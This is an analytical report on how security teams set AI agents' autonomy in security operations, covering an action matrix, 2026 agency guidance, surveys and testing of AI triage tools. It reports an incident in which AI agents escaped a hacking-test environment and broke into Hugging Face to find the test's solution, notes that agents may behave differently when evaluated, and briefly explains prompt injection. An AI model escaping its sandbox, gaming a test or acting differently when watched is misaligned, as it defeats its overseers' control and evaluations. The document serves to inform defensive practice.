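The hardest distinction to draw is between writing and deleting. An action is a write if the AI itself could put everything back in the same system, with the permissions it already has and without a saved copy. Otherwise, it is a delete. Isolating a laptop is a write because the AI can reconnect it. Killing a suspicious program is a delete because the contents of its memory are lost, even if the program starts again. Those contents may have been the only evidence of what the intruder did. Quarantining a file is also a delete because the file can be restored only from the stored copy.

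A delete still counts as a delete when the data is backed up, because labelling it a write would hide the damage it could do if the backup failed. But a backup can justify a higher level of autonomy, because the team sets the level by weighing each action's blast radius and reversibility. For example, if an agent purges phishing emails from mailboxes, one mistake can destroy a genuine message, so a person should approve each removal. If the agent instead moves them to a quarantine from which an administrator can restore them, the team may let it handle routine cases alone. The action is still a delete, and the row lists the quarantine as a safeguard.

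Some actions belong to more than one class. An agent that disables a supplier's account and notifies the supplier in a single step both writes and sends, so the stricter of the two levels applies. A script belongs to every class that covers something it could do. If nobody can predict its effects, a person has to inspect and approve each run.

Here is a row for logins like the payroll clerk's, with invented limits:

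| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Suspicious staff login, starting when the detector flags a login from a new country |
| Read | Independent: login, device and mail-rule records of the flagged account |
| Write | Conditional: disables up to five ordinary accounts an hour, if the device is unknown and a new forwarding rule has appeared |
| Delete | Conditional: ends the open sessions of an account it is disabling |
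| Send | Advisory: drafts a message to the employee |
| Accountable person | SOC manager |
| Gate | An analyst approves lockouts of payroll and administrator accounts, and any beyond the fifth; the help desk can reopen an account at any hour |
| Residual risk and safeguard | An employee may lose an hour's work; the help desk answers lockout calls first |
| Grounds for a change | Two wrongful lockouts in a quarter lower "write" and "delete" to supervised; two quarters without one are grounds for raising the hourly limit |
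| Expiry | Six months |

Ending a session counts as a delete because the AI can't restore it, and the clerk has to sign in again. If the row had kept deletes at the supervised level, the whole lockout would have needed approval, and an intruder who was already signed in could have carried on until an analyst responded. The row has no entry for spending because the workflow doesn't involve any.

The accountable person answers for the AI's actions and decides whether to renew, raise or lower its levels. The gate is the point at which someone can approve an action beforehand, interrupt it or reverse it. Both depend on software that enforces the row. If the login service can't hold payroll lockouts for approval and nobody can check them by hand, the company has to choose a stricter level that it can enforce. An agent that works in several workflows also needs a separate identity for each, because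 with a single identity it would have the permissions of the row that allows the most in every workflow.

Attackers can also write some of what the agent reads. In a prompt injection, they hide instructions in an email or other text, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its owner. Under the matrix, if a workflow includes text that attackers could have written, actions that could do a lot of damage or are hard to reverse should stay at the supervised level or below, or have tighter limits. With the cap of five lockouts an hour, for example, an injected instruction could still lock some people out, but not the whole staff.

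Blast radius and reversibility both describe C. The matrix has no column for L, the loss from leaving an attack alone, so a team that uses it may require approval for a disruptive action even when the attack would do far more harm than the disruption.

Closing an alert also fits the classes badly. It counts as a write because the AI can reopen the alert in a second, but reopening it doesn't undo what an intruder did in the meantime. A team has to judge whether the consequences can be reversed, as well as whether the action can. In one of the template's example rows, an AI closes duplicate reports of software flaws and a person checks a sample of the closed reports every week. A SOC could check closed alerts in the same way.

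### Earning autonomy and losing it

Under the matrix, a team writes down in advance what would raise or lower a level. In the template's example for isolating machines, the AI begins at the supervised level. If its isolations are accurate for a quarter, that is grounds for letting it isolate up to five workstations per incident by itself, provided the detection is high-confidence. Two false isolations in a quarter are grounds for keeping it at the supervised level or returning it there. Only the accountable person can grant more autonomy, however good the record. A significant change of model reopens the decision because the new version may behave differently.

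Every row also has an expiry date. If nobody renews the row in time, every level above supervised drops to supervised, and the agent needs approval even to search a log. The inconvenience is meant to push the manager to look at the evidence and renew the row, change it or retire the agent. But analysts might start approving the extra requests without checking them, and the agent would then in effect keep its autonomy even though nobody had renewed the row.

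A quarter without mistakes may be weak evidence that the AI is reliable. Suppose the AI proposes 20 isolations and all of them are right. An AI that is wrong 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting 20 right in a row, so the true error rate could be nearly 14%. That hardly matters for laptops, where the threshold allows many mistakes. To show with similar confidence that the AI's server isolations are right more than 88.9% of the time, the company would need 26 correct ones in a row. At two a quarter, that would take more than three years, and a new model would probably arrive before then.

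The record also has to include the bad proposals that analysts refused while supervising the AI, because these are the best evidence of what it would have done alone. An AI that proposes isolation only in the most obvious cases will have no false isolations on its record but will miss most intruders, so the team also needs to know what it missed before giving it more freedom.

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, six government agencies warn that language-model agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them, so a good record under supervision might overstate how well an agent will behave alone. The agencies recommend increasing autonomy in stages, evaluating the agent continuously and withdrawing access after failures. They also want controls that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it does something unexpected. This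 is quicker than waiting for an accountable person to lower the agent's level, which could matter if the agent is disabling accounts in the middle of the night.

### How strict the official advice is

The six agencies, from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, published their guidance on 1 May 2026. It covers all kinds of agents, including those that approve purchases or install software updates. In the introduction, the agencies say organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give them broad or unrestricted access, which is stricter than anything in the matrix. They also suggest considering other solutions first, such as dropping a repetitive task that has little value.

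The detailed recommendations from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are less restrictive. They ask organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. A person should approve any action for which an error would do serious damage, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. Someone should also review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when approval is needed.

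For high-stakes actions, the agencies recommend agreement between several agents as well as human approval. That advice would be of little use if agents were never involved in such actions. The guidance is most consistent if the low-risk limit applies only to what agents do alone, but the agencies don't say this or define "low-risk". Locking a clerk's account could count as low-risk because the help desk can reopen it in minutes, or as sensitive because it requires control over other people's accounts.

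Guidance written for defenders is more permissive. On 27 May the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to limit autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". In the same list, it asked for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions". Disabling an account changes its state, so taken literally, this means an analyst must approve every lockout. But the directorate also foresees AI running several response playbooks at once and at machine speed, while people oversee the high-impact decisions. The most likely reading is that approving a narrow, reversible playbook also approves the actions it contains.

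In uncertain cases, the Australian Signals Directorate says the AI should propose a way to contain the attack and leave the decision to a human responder. This is consistent with the threshold rule, under which uncertainty about p is a reason to find out more. During recovery, the directorate says people should approve destructive or irreversible steps, such as restoring a system or rolling back data. Restoring from a backup can overwrite any changes made since the backup was taken.

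A joint edition, NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026), followed on 12 August, with the British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies joining the Australians as co-authors. The two American agencies that helped write the 1 May guidance are not listed.

Between the two editions, AI agents running on OpenAI models got out of the environment where their hacking ability was being tested and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models, to look for the test's solution. In a notice of 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said the agents had got online partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted. It added that OpenAI had intentionally left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity.

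In its July notice, the directorate called agents a potential "force multiplier" for defence and encouraged organisations to continue adopting AI. It advised them to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and to widen an agent's autonomy as their confidence and assurance measures mature. The notice presents low-risk use as a starting point, whereas the introduction to the May guidance on agents presents it as a limit. The difference may be one of emphasis, because the guidance's conclusion also describes low-risk tasks as a beginning.

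Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its interim advice on 20 August and is preparing formal guidance to replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC asks organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs and how much risk they will accept before choosing controls. In Turner's account, the advice sets no general rule limiting agents to low-risk tasks. For riskier uses, the NCSC wants human oversight, technical limits that the agent can't override by itself, and named people responsible for what it does.

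The British advice is stricter about containing the agent. Turner reports that agents should always run in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which machines and services they can reach. Where possible, the organisation should block all network access except the connections the agent needs. It should also be able to halt the agent immediately, if necessary by cutting it off from the model that drives it.

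These limits are easier to apply to an agent that tests software than to one that defends a whole company. A SOC agent that can isolate any laptop must be able to send commands that affect every laptop. The company can still restrict it to the isolation command and keep it from opening files or connecting to the laptops directly.

The NCSC also suggests that organisations start by running autonomous agents in office hours, when more people are watching, and add nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. The drawback for a SOC is that an agent would help most on nights and weekends. Under this scheme, the agent would not have been running when the intruder logged in to the payroll account at 03:12. To reduce this drawback, the SOC could let the agent investigate and propose actions overnight, but have it wake an analyst before it changes anything.

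After incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions on the open internet, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that relying only on detection after the fact would not be enough. He was talking about advanced AI in general, but the point applies to the independent level, where an audit can reveal that the agent deleted the wrong records but comes too late to stop it.

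The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a broader approach in its Cyber AI Profile, published as a preliminary draft in December 2025. The draft applies NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to AI, and one of its three areas is using AI for defence. The framework describes the results an organisation should achieve but leaves the methods up to it. It is therefore more useful for finding gaps in a security programme than for deciding whether an agent may lock an account.

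### The case against confining agents to low-risk tasks

Limiting agents to low-risk tasks can seem backwards, because an intruder on the payment server is a bigger emergency than one on a laptop, and a quick response is worth more there. The threshold rule supports this objection. Suppose wrongly isolating the server still costs $400,000, but isolating it in time would avert a loss of $10 million. The threshold is then 400,000 ÷ 10,400,000, or 3.8%, the same as for the laptop. A company that looks only at the damage a mistake could do would make the agent wait, although under the rule, the agent should act even on fairly weak evidence.

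*Assume autonomy*, an opinion article in Computer Weekly, makes a similar argument about speed. Attackers' AI can find a vulnerability, exploit it and move through a network without human help, so the time defenders spend checking and escalating becomes a weakness. But the article's conditions for autonomous defence are close to the agencies' own: tightly scoped actions, quick rollback and autonomy that increases as confidence grows. It also warns that a company can't safely automate decisions about a network it doesn't understand.

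British officials accept part of the objection. In *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, cites security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers have technical problems while defenders have political ones. An attacker mainly needs a method that works, but a defender who wants an agent to block connections or change settings has to persuade the people whose systems might stop working. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports Chismon's "inconvenient truth" that autonomous defence might therefore struggle to keep up with AI-enabled attacks.

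Chismon proposes estimating how risky each defensive action is and automating the least risky ones first. According to ITPro, these often involve advising a person rather than changing a system. He also wants research into how to prove that a supposedly low-risk action is low-risk. For example, an AI might analyse traffic logs to show that the company knows every route by which its customers connect. An agent could then block the other routes with little danger of cutting anyone off. Such research would replace a guess about C in the threshold rule with a measurement, which might allow agents to take on actions that now look too dangerous.

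The agencies have another reason for caution, which the rule leaves out. The rule assumes that a wrong action is the intended action taken at the wrong time, such as isolating a healthy server. But an agent with access to the payment server might also do other things there, through its own error or an attacker's manipulation. The true C is then the worst that its permissions allow. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners conclude that, until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and should put resilience, reversibility and the containment of risk ahead of efficiency.

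The Hugging Face intrusion makes this concern more credible, because the models there, in order to complete their task, did things nobody had asked for. It is a poor guide to how often a SOC agent would do the same, since OpenAI was testing the models' maximum hacking ability with safeguards off. The concern applies less to a fixed playbook whose credentials allow only a single command, because it might isolate the wrong server but can't take any other kind of action.

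Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports another part of the British response. ARTEX is one of several frameworks in which a group of AI agents looks for ways into a system. They were built for legitimate security testing, but criminals have adopted them. The NCSC argues that the attacks mostly exploit easy openings such as default passwords, leaked credentials and faulty settings. Companies can close these without using agents themselves. The agency expects AI and agentic defence to become the best answer eventually, but thinks the programmes need time to mature. The NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes one that Britain is building for agentic detection, analysis and response.

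Better passwords will keep out many intruders, but they don't help much once one is on the payment server. The agencies are asking organisations to accept a slower response then, in return for less danger from their own agents. The two Australian-led guides of May and the July notice contain no estimate of how much damage the slower response would allow. The advice is sensible for an agent with wide permissions and no track record, but harder to defend for a narrow action that the company has tested and can reverse in minutes.

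A company can sometimes avoid the choice by designing a smaller action. Instead of isolating the payment server, the agent could block only its connections to addresses it has never contacted before, and payments would continue. If a mistake then costs $20,000 instead of $400,000, and the block still averts a loss of $50,000, the threshold falls from 88.9% to 28.6%. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs recommends a similar approach in Global Security Mag's *AI set to help cyber attackers more than defenders", UK official warns*. He would approve classes of low-risk, reversible actions in advance, each with a clear owner and a tested way to undo it, and leave changes with wide or uncertain effects to people. For the payment server, someone would have to list its normal connections and test the block on an ordinary working day before the agent needs to use it.

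## What organisations let AI do in practice

In *Navigating Autonomy* (2024), Roch, Sievers and colleagues interviewed 27 security experts from 23 organisations about how much autonomy to give AI. Most were senior managers, including 16 chief information security officers (CISOs), and they had worked in security for 15 years on average. In the interviews, held between November 2023 and January 2024, the experts said how much automation would suit each of their own tasks and sorted the tasks by how feasible and how desirable it would be to use AI.

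### How security managers weigh a task

Roch and colleagues used the interviews to build a two-stage decision framework. In the first stage, the manager considers whether a person or an AI is better suited to the task, how urgent the task is, and how far she trusts the AI. Her trust depends on whether someone can oversee the AI's work, on her own experience with AI, and on whether she can see how it reached a result. She uses these judgements in the second stage, where she weighs the risks of using AI against what the organisation would gain by using it in place of a person. The risks depend on how often the AI makes mistakes, how much damage a mistake could do, and whether anyone could reverse it.

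Much of this resembles the threshold rule. If an attack would be expensive and the AI's action reversible, the experts would rather let the AI act too early and undo the action later than have it wait. One manager pointed out that ransomware sometimes goes from first infection to outbreak in less than an hour. But the rule depends on how often a particular tool is right, while a manager's trust also reflects what she has seen of AI elsewhere. Some experts trusted AI less because people had misused it for propaganda, which is weak evidence of whether a particular agent can safely lock an account.

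The experts' preferences fell into five levels:

| Level | Where the experts wanted it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Work that needs context, creativity or personal responsibility | Summarising information for risk management |
| Human approval | Far-reaching actions that can wait | Isolating machines or patching software in a major incident |
| Human veto | Far-reaching actions, or ones that are hard to reverse | The experts had difficulty applying this level |
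| Execute and inform | Urgent work, or actions that someone can undo | Configuring firewalls, testing the company's own defences |
| Fully automated | Routine work, or work with little impact | Security monitoring, assigning and checking user privileges |

Some of the examples don't quite fit the reasons. Isolating a machine is often urgent and usually reversible, so it would also fit "execute and inform", though the experts may have been thinking of different machines. Assigning user privileges is routine in that it happens every day, but giving an intruder administrator rights would be one of the worst mistakes an AI doing this work could make. A manager who classifies work by how often it is done can easily miss this risk.

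Roch and colleagues took their levels from an existing taxonomy, and unlike the conditional level, none of those levels sets fixed limits for the AI. An expert who wanted to let an agent lock at most five accounts an hour therefore had no obvious level to choose. The difficulty with vetoes also matters, because playbooks are commonly designed to go ahead unless someone objects.

The framework is better evidence of what managers consider than of what they let AI do, because the experts were mostly imagining how they would use it. Language-model agents have also become far more capable since the interviews. Roch and colleagues acknowledge that interviews with 27 people can't show how common a view is.

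### Confidence by task

A larger survey gives some idea of which tasks practitioners trust AI with. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports answers to questions from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, by 536 IT and security professionals whose organisations were using AI or planning to. The security company Backslash sponsored the survey, and Bromiley works for Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs.

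SANS asked respondents how confident they were in AI's security decisions "without human interaction" and let them tick as many kinds of decision as they liked:

| Decision | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Classifying threats | 49% |
| Prioritising vulnerabilities | 40% |
| Alert triage | 37% |
| Incident response | 37% |
| Confirming that a threat is real | 30% |
| Detecting anomalies in behaviour | 29% |

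No kind of decision was ticked by a majority of respondents, but an empty box doesn't necessarily mean distrust. The respondent may never have used AI for that task, or may trust it only with a weekly check. The ranking of the decisions is therefore more informative than the percentages. Bromiley explains the ranking by saying that AI tends to be good at sorting things into known categories and bad at judging situations that are new or depend on context. In the payroll example, an AI can readily label the alert as a possible stolen password, but to confirm the threat it would have to know whether the clerk was on holiday.

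This does not easily explain why more respondents had confidence in AI for incident response than for confirming that a threat is real, since a response normally depends on that confirmation. "Incident response" covers everything from cutting off a server to writing the report afterwards, so respondents probably had different jobs in mind.

Organisations also use AI for work where they have little confidence in it. Anomaly detection ranked last for unreviewed decisions, yet it was among the most common uses of AI in the survey, at 39%. The most likely reason is that analysts review the anomalies the AI finds, but SANS didn't publish the overlap between the two answers.

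SANS also asked respondents how often in the past year an AI security tool's guidance had led their team in the wrong direction. About a third (32%) said never, 23% said one to five times, 20% said six to ten, 13% said 11 to 20 and 9% said more than 20. Most teams that use these tools therefore know they followed bad advice at least once that year.

These counts don't give an error rate, because nobody asked how much advice the teams had received. A team misled five times in 50 alerts has a much worse tool than one misled 25 times in 50,000, but the second team would appear in the survey's worst group. A team that answered "never" may have a good tool, may hardly use it, or may not have noticed the errors. The same problem affects the share reporting significant shortcomings in AI threat detection and response, which rose from 45% in 2025 to 63% in 2026. Dave Shackleford, a SANS instructor,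 thinks teams now run AI at a scale where its faults show, and that the AI itself hasn't got worse.

### How much authority organisations say they grant

Surveys by companies that sell security products or advice come closer to the question of authority. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports one by Strike48, which sells an agent platform for SOCs. Arctic Wolf (2026), which runs security operations for other companies, hired Sapio Research to carry out another. The consultancy EY published its own in *AI in cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

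| Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strike48, second half of 2026 | 534 security and IT leaders in Britain, Canada and the US, at organisations with at least 200 employees | 47% keep people executing or pre-approving actions; 23% let agents act within defined boundaries; 30% grant high or full autonomy |
| Arctic Wolf | 1,350 security and IT decision-makers in 18 countries | 53% trust AI with narrowly defined actions, such as blocking malicious addresses at a firewall |
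| EY | 500 US security leaders at companies with revenue of at least $500 million | 85% require a human in the loop for all critical security decisions |

On the five-level scale, 47% of the teams in Strike48's figures keep agents at the advisory or supervised level, and 23% use the conditional level. The remaining 30% seems high compared with official advice to limit agents to low-risk tasks, and it is well above the 7% of AI users in the SANS survey who called their deployment fully autonomous, with "very little oversight". But an agent's autonomy can vary by action, and Strike48's figures put each team in only one group. A team whose agent closes duplicate alerts on its own but needs approval to isolate a server could reasonably place itself in any of the three groups.

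Arctic Wolf presents its 53% as strikingly low, and it does seem low for a task Mohsin and colleagues consider suitable for high or full autonomy. The company says the other respondents hold back because a false alarm might trigger the block. In the same survey, 72% said AI was better than humans at identifying threats. These answers are compatible because a false identification does no harm until something acts on it, whereas blocking the wrong address may cut off a customer.

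It is less clear whether the 53% measures trust or permission. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) describes blocking malicious addresses and domains as the only activity that most companies in this survey *allowed* AI agents to perform. A company can trust an agent to do something but not allow it, perhaps because its firewall software can't limit the number of blocks, and it can allow something that its analysts don't trust. If the survey asked about permission, the 53% measures reliance on AI agents, which Arctic Wolf has reported as trust.

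EY's 85% figure depends heavily on the word "critical", which each company can define for itself. In the same survey, 30% said that agents already largely run their detection of advanced persistent threats (long, stealthy intrusions). If everyone answered both questions, at least 15% of companies have agents largely running that work while requiring people to make every critical decision. The two are compatible if agents find intruders and people decide how to respond. The 85% figure doesn't measure whether those people have time to examine a request before approving it.

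Strike48 also asked what teams would need before they trusted agents with more autonomy. Infosecurity Magazine lists the five most common answers:

- a record of accurate results on the team's own systems (57%)
- complete logs of what the agent did and which data it used (53%)
- limits that software enforces, so that the agent can't simply ignore them (46%)
- a clear definition of what each agent's job covers (44%)
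- a dependable way to undo whatever the agent does (40%)

All five conditions have a counterpart in the Security Autonomy Matrix or the agencies' guidance. Reversibility ranks last, which is a little surprising given how strongly official advice emphasises it. The most popular condition is also the slowest to meet for rare actions such as isolating a server, whereas a company could test the undo command within a week.

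### Why 36% and 74% are not a trend

Strike48's *Agentic Security Survey* (2026) found that 36% of security leaders had AI agents in production in May 2026. A later Strike48 survey found that 74% had deployed them. Together, these figures suggest that the use of agents doubled within months.

The May survey had only 100 respondents, so even if Strike48 had picked them at random, the true share could have been anywhere from about 27% to 45%. That range doesn't reach 74%, so the small sample can't explain the whole difference. The surveys also sampled different groups. The May survey covered CISOs, their deputies and security directors, while the other covered 534 security and IT leaders and left out organisations with fewer than 200 employees or no security operations. IT leaders may know of agents that a CISO wouldn't count, and larger organisations may have adopted them sooner.

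The questions may also have differed. In May, Strike48 counted the 36% with agents in production "for at least one use case" separately from those piloting (34%) or evaluating (46%) them. Those shares add up to 116%, so some respondents chose more than one answer. The press release, Strike48 (2026), describes the same 36% as having agents in production for "a single use case", which would exclude anyone with more than one. The 74% said they had "deployed" agents in their SOC, and some may have meant a pilot. Real growth may well account for part of the increase. To measure it, Strike48 would have to ask the same kind of people the same question twice.

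Other surveys from the same year match neither number. A report by the security company Flashpoint, covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*, found that 25% of teams were actively using agentic AI for defence. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports that 40% of 250 security leaders and practitioners ran AI of any kind in their SOC. Depending on which survey an organisation uses, it could conclude either that it is behind its competitors or that it is not.

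### What stated trust can show

Wording affects answers about trust even more. Torq (2026), another company that sells AI for SOCs, found that 97% of 450 security leaders were confident that AI can handle alert triage. In the SANS survey, 37% ticked triage as something they would trust AI to decide without a person. "Can handle" may include an AI that sorts the queue for an analyst to check, which the SANS wording excludes. Only 35% of Torq's respondents had deployed AI for triage, so even very high confidence that AI can do a task is weak evidence that an organisation has handed it over.

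Strike48's May survey shows a similar gap, with 84% of respondents agreeing that AI agents should be doing the work of Tier 1 analysts, who watch and sort alerts, but only 22% ready to automate it fully. A leader who wants agents to do the work and an analyst to approve the results could consistently give both answers, though Strike48 treats the difference as a gap between belief and action.

Answers also vary by role. In *Chapter 3* of a report by Darktrace, which sells AI security tools, 18% of executives said the AI in their SOC had high autonomy, meaning it could act independently and take some remedial actions. People in other roles said so less often. Darktrace suggests that leaders overestimate how advanced their technology is, and that practitioners are more realistic.

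SANS found a similar difference over governance when it put the same question to a separate group of 57 senior security leaders. Half of them reported a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of practitioners. Bromiley concludes that the programmes may exist mainly on paper, or that leaders and practitioners mean different things by "formal". Both are plausible, but with only 57 leaders, the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 28 points, even if both samples were random. The leaders may also have worked for different organisations from the practitioners, which could explain the gap.

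A formal decision about AI's authority may not reach the people doing the work. In the SANS survey, 41% of respondents said their organisations used generative AI for security tasks under strict policy, while 39% said the use was informal, with no policy. In another SANS survey, reported in Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026), 79% of SOCs used AI tools but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. If an analyst pastes a log into a chatbot and closes the alert on its advice, the organisation has let AI influence the decision without anyone having decided how much authority it should have.

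Surveys can show which tasks worry people and what evidence would reassure them, but they are a poor way to learn how much an AI does. Even a figure that sounds like a measurement can rest on estimates. For example, *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution* (ITPro, 2026) cites a report by the security company ExtraHop in which 68% of detections needed manual intervention. That figure comes from respondents' answers, and "intervention" could mean a full investigation or a single click.

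A SOC can get better information about itself from its own systems. The login service lists the accounts the agent can disable. The agent's logs show which actions it took without approval, and the approval records show how long analysts looked at requests and how often they refused them. The agent's credentials are a better guide to its authority than what managers say. For example, managers may say that a person makes every critical decision when the credentials let the agent disable the chief executive's account.

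### Widening an AI's authority and taking it back

The experts Roch and colleagues interviewed described building trust in an AI much as they would with a new employee. They would start it on less important tasks with little autonomy, watch it closely, and give it more significant work once its results had proved reliable. One manager expected the need for oversight to shrink as people saw how good the output was. Another called AI a great support but warned against "blind trust", and his rule was "never trust, and verify". Roch and colleagues point out that if experts always insist on the final say, the AI may not react in time during an attack and won't relieve them of much repetitive work.

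Trust can also end early, as it did for one expert who was put off using AI for security work after their organisation tested an AI tool and the test went badly. Dropping that tool may have been right, but giving up on AI for other tasks is harder to justify, because one tool's failure at one job may be weak evidence about a different tool doing another. This is the lack of specificity that Lee and See describe, and it can deprive a SOC of useful help, just as overtrust can let an intruder through.

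Kohgadai reports that 46% of teams that built their own AI tools for the SOC have scrapped or replaced them. Prophet Security, which published the survey, sells an alternative to home-made tools, and a team might replace an accurate tool because it was expensive to maintain.

Strike48's co-founder Tim Leehealey says that teams that use AI agents for only one purpose distrust the agents' output most. He blames their practice of building agents with one long prompt meant to cover all of triage, and recommends giving agents narrow jobs with fixed steps. Infosecurity Magazine notes that trust seems to rise as teams add uses and put governance in place. Distrust could also be the cause of limited use, since a team that distrusts its first agent has little reason to deploy a second.

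One respondent to the SANS survey described treating AI as "a digital intern" whose work the team checks. The respondent also worried that staff who stopped practising the work would be unable to take over when the AI failed. The comparison suits a team that is starting cautiously, but it can mislead a manager deciding whether to stop checking because, unlike an intern, an AI can change overnight when its vendor replaces the underlying model.

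## Checking AI advice before acting on it

A security team can test an AI tool before relying on it and check individual outputs before acting on them. Testing shows how often the tool errs and on which kinds of alert. Checking an output can stop a particular error, such as locking out the wrong employee, but each check takes an analyst's time. No team can check everything, so it needs the test results to decide which outputs to check.

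### Why accuracy is the wrong number

Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, of which 100 are real threats. An AI flags some for the analysts and closes the rest. It flags 95 of the real threats (95% recall) and 2% of the harmless alerts (its false-positive rate).

| | Flagged | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threat | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

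The AI sorts 9,797 alerts correctly, so its vendor can truthfully advertise 98% accuracy. But only 95 of the 293 alerts it flags are real, a precision of 32%. Accuracy is a poor guide here because nearly all the alerts are harmless, so even a tool that closed every alert unread would be 99% accurate.

Precision also changes with the mix of alerts, even if the tool stays the same. With equal numbers of real and harmless alerts, this AI's precision would be 98%. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a working SOC in which 0.01% of network alerts were associated with true attacks. At that rate, fewer than one in 200 of the AI's flags would be real. A vendor's precision figure therefore means little unless the buyer knows what share of the test alerts was real.

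The five threats that the AI closed are a bigger worry, because nobody is due to look at them again. If an analyst rereads 200 of the 9,707 closed alerts at random, the chance of finding any of the five is only about 10%, because each has a 97.9% chance of being left out of the sample and 0.979⁵ is about 90%. Even if the AI had closed all 100 threats, the analyst would find none of them about one time in eight. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five, the team would have to reread about 4,400 alerts. At ten minutes each, that would take more than 90 eight-hour shifts.

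The team can improve its chances by choosing which alerts to check. Suppose four of the five missed threats are among 1,000 closed alerts on payroll and administrator accounts. A sample of 200 from that group has a 59% chance of including at least one. The team should still check a random sample of the rest, because it may be wrong about where the AI errs.

### Testing a tool before relying on it

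Before the AI starts closing alerts, there are no closed alerts to sample, but a team can test it on past incidents. The team loads old logs into a test copy of the SIEM, gives the AI one alert at a time and compares its verdicts with what investigators eventually found. The AI should have to search for the evidence itself, because giving it the relevant records would leave much of the investigation untested. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this kind called ALERT-BENCH, which feeds four days of recorded logs into a working SIEM with the original timestamps and hides the right answers until the AI has decided.

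A team can repeat a replay whenever the vendor changes the model, but the replay covers only incidents that somebody noticed. If an analyst wrongly closed an alert last year, the replay will count the AI's correct escalation of it as a mistake.

A team can also run the AI in parallel with its existing tools and analysts, on live alerts but without letting it close or change anything. The team can then investigate the cases where the two disagree and use the overlap to estimate roughly how many threats each missed. Suppose that over three months the existing process finds 30 real threats and the AI finds 40, with 24 in common. The AI found 24 of the existing process's 30, which suggests that it catches 80% of real threats. If the two find threats independently, the total is about 40 × 30 ÷ 24, or 50. Together they found 46, which leaves about four that neither found. The true number missed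 is probably higher, because both use the same logs and tend to find the obvious attacks.

If real attacks are rare, a parallel run may take years to produce a useful figure for recall. Planting attacks is quicker. Testers carry out harmless versions of known techniques, and the team checks whether the AI escalates the resulting alerts. An AI that catches 38 of 40 planted attacks scores 95%, though with so few attacks its true recall could be anywhere from about 83% to 99%. The exercise should also include harmless look-alikes, such as a clerk logging in from a business trip, because otherwise a tool that escalated everything would score 100%. Even then, the exercise covers only the techniques the testers thought of.

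In the SANS survey, Bromiley reports that 52% of respondents validate their AI through periodic reviews, 49% through incident post-mortems, 41% by running it alongside traditional systems and 29% against industry benchmarks. He considers running the two side by side the most rigorous of these methods. A change in the AI's behaviour can go unnoticed between periodic reviews, and post-mortems only cover intrusions that someone has noticed.

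The same respondents are more likely to track time and cost savings (45%) than precision (37%), recall (25%) or the false-positive rate (17%). Precision is fairly easy to measure because analysts investigate flagged alerts anyway, but to measure recall, someone has to look for threats where the AI found none. If a team tracked only savings, a tool that closed all 10,000 alerts would look successful even if some of them were real threats.

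Tests should cover the product as installed, since the model is only part of it. ASD (2026), the Australian agency's update on the software that coordinates AI models, cites tests in which this software mattered as much as the model. Those tests were about finding software flaws, but Tsegai and colleagues found something similar in triage. GPT-4.1 missed between 3.1% and 70.2% of attack alerts, depending on how the software organised the investigation. When they kept the software the same and changed the model, one small model caught 93% of attack alerts and another of nearly the same size caught 9%.

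### What the public tests measure

Public benchmarks can help a team choose which products to test, but the most relevant results need careful reading. On ALERT-BENCH, Tsegai and colleagues compared five common ways of organising an investigation, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Each closed at least 40.4% of the attack-related alerts. The researchers then built a system called AIDA, in which one agent gathers evidence and commits to a verdict, a second challenges it and a third decides. AIDA also requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. It closed seven of the 225 attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

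These figures count alerts, and one intruder can set off hundreds. If a tool closes 40% of an intruder's alerts, the rest may still expose the intruder. The figures also depend heavily on two kinds of web scanning, which produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts. AIDA missed four of the other five, including one of the two in which the attacker gained higher privileges. Five alerts are too few to show how often AIDA would miss such attacks, but a SOC would care about them far more than about another scan. In the test, 18% of alerts came from attacks. If only 1% did and AIDA's error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall from 95% to about 45%.

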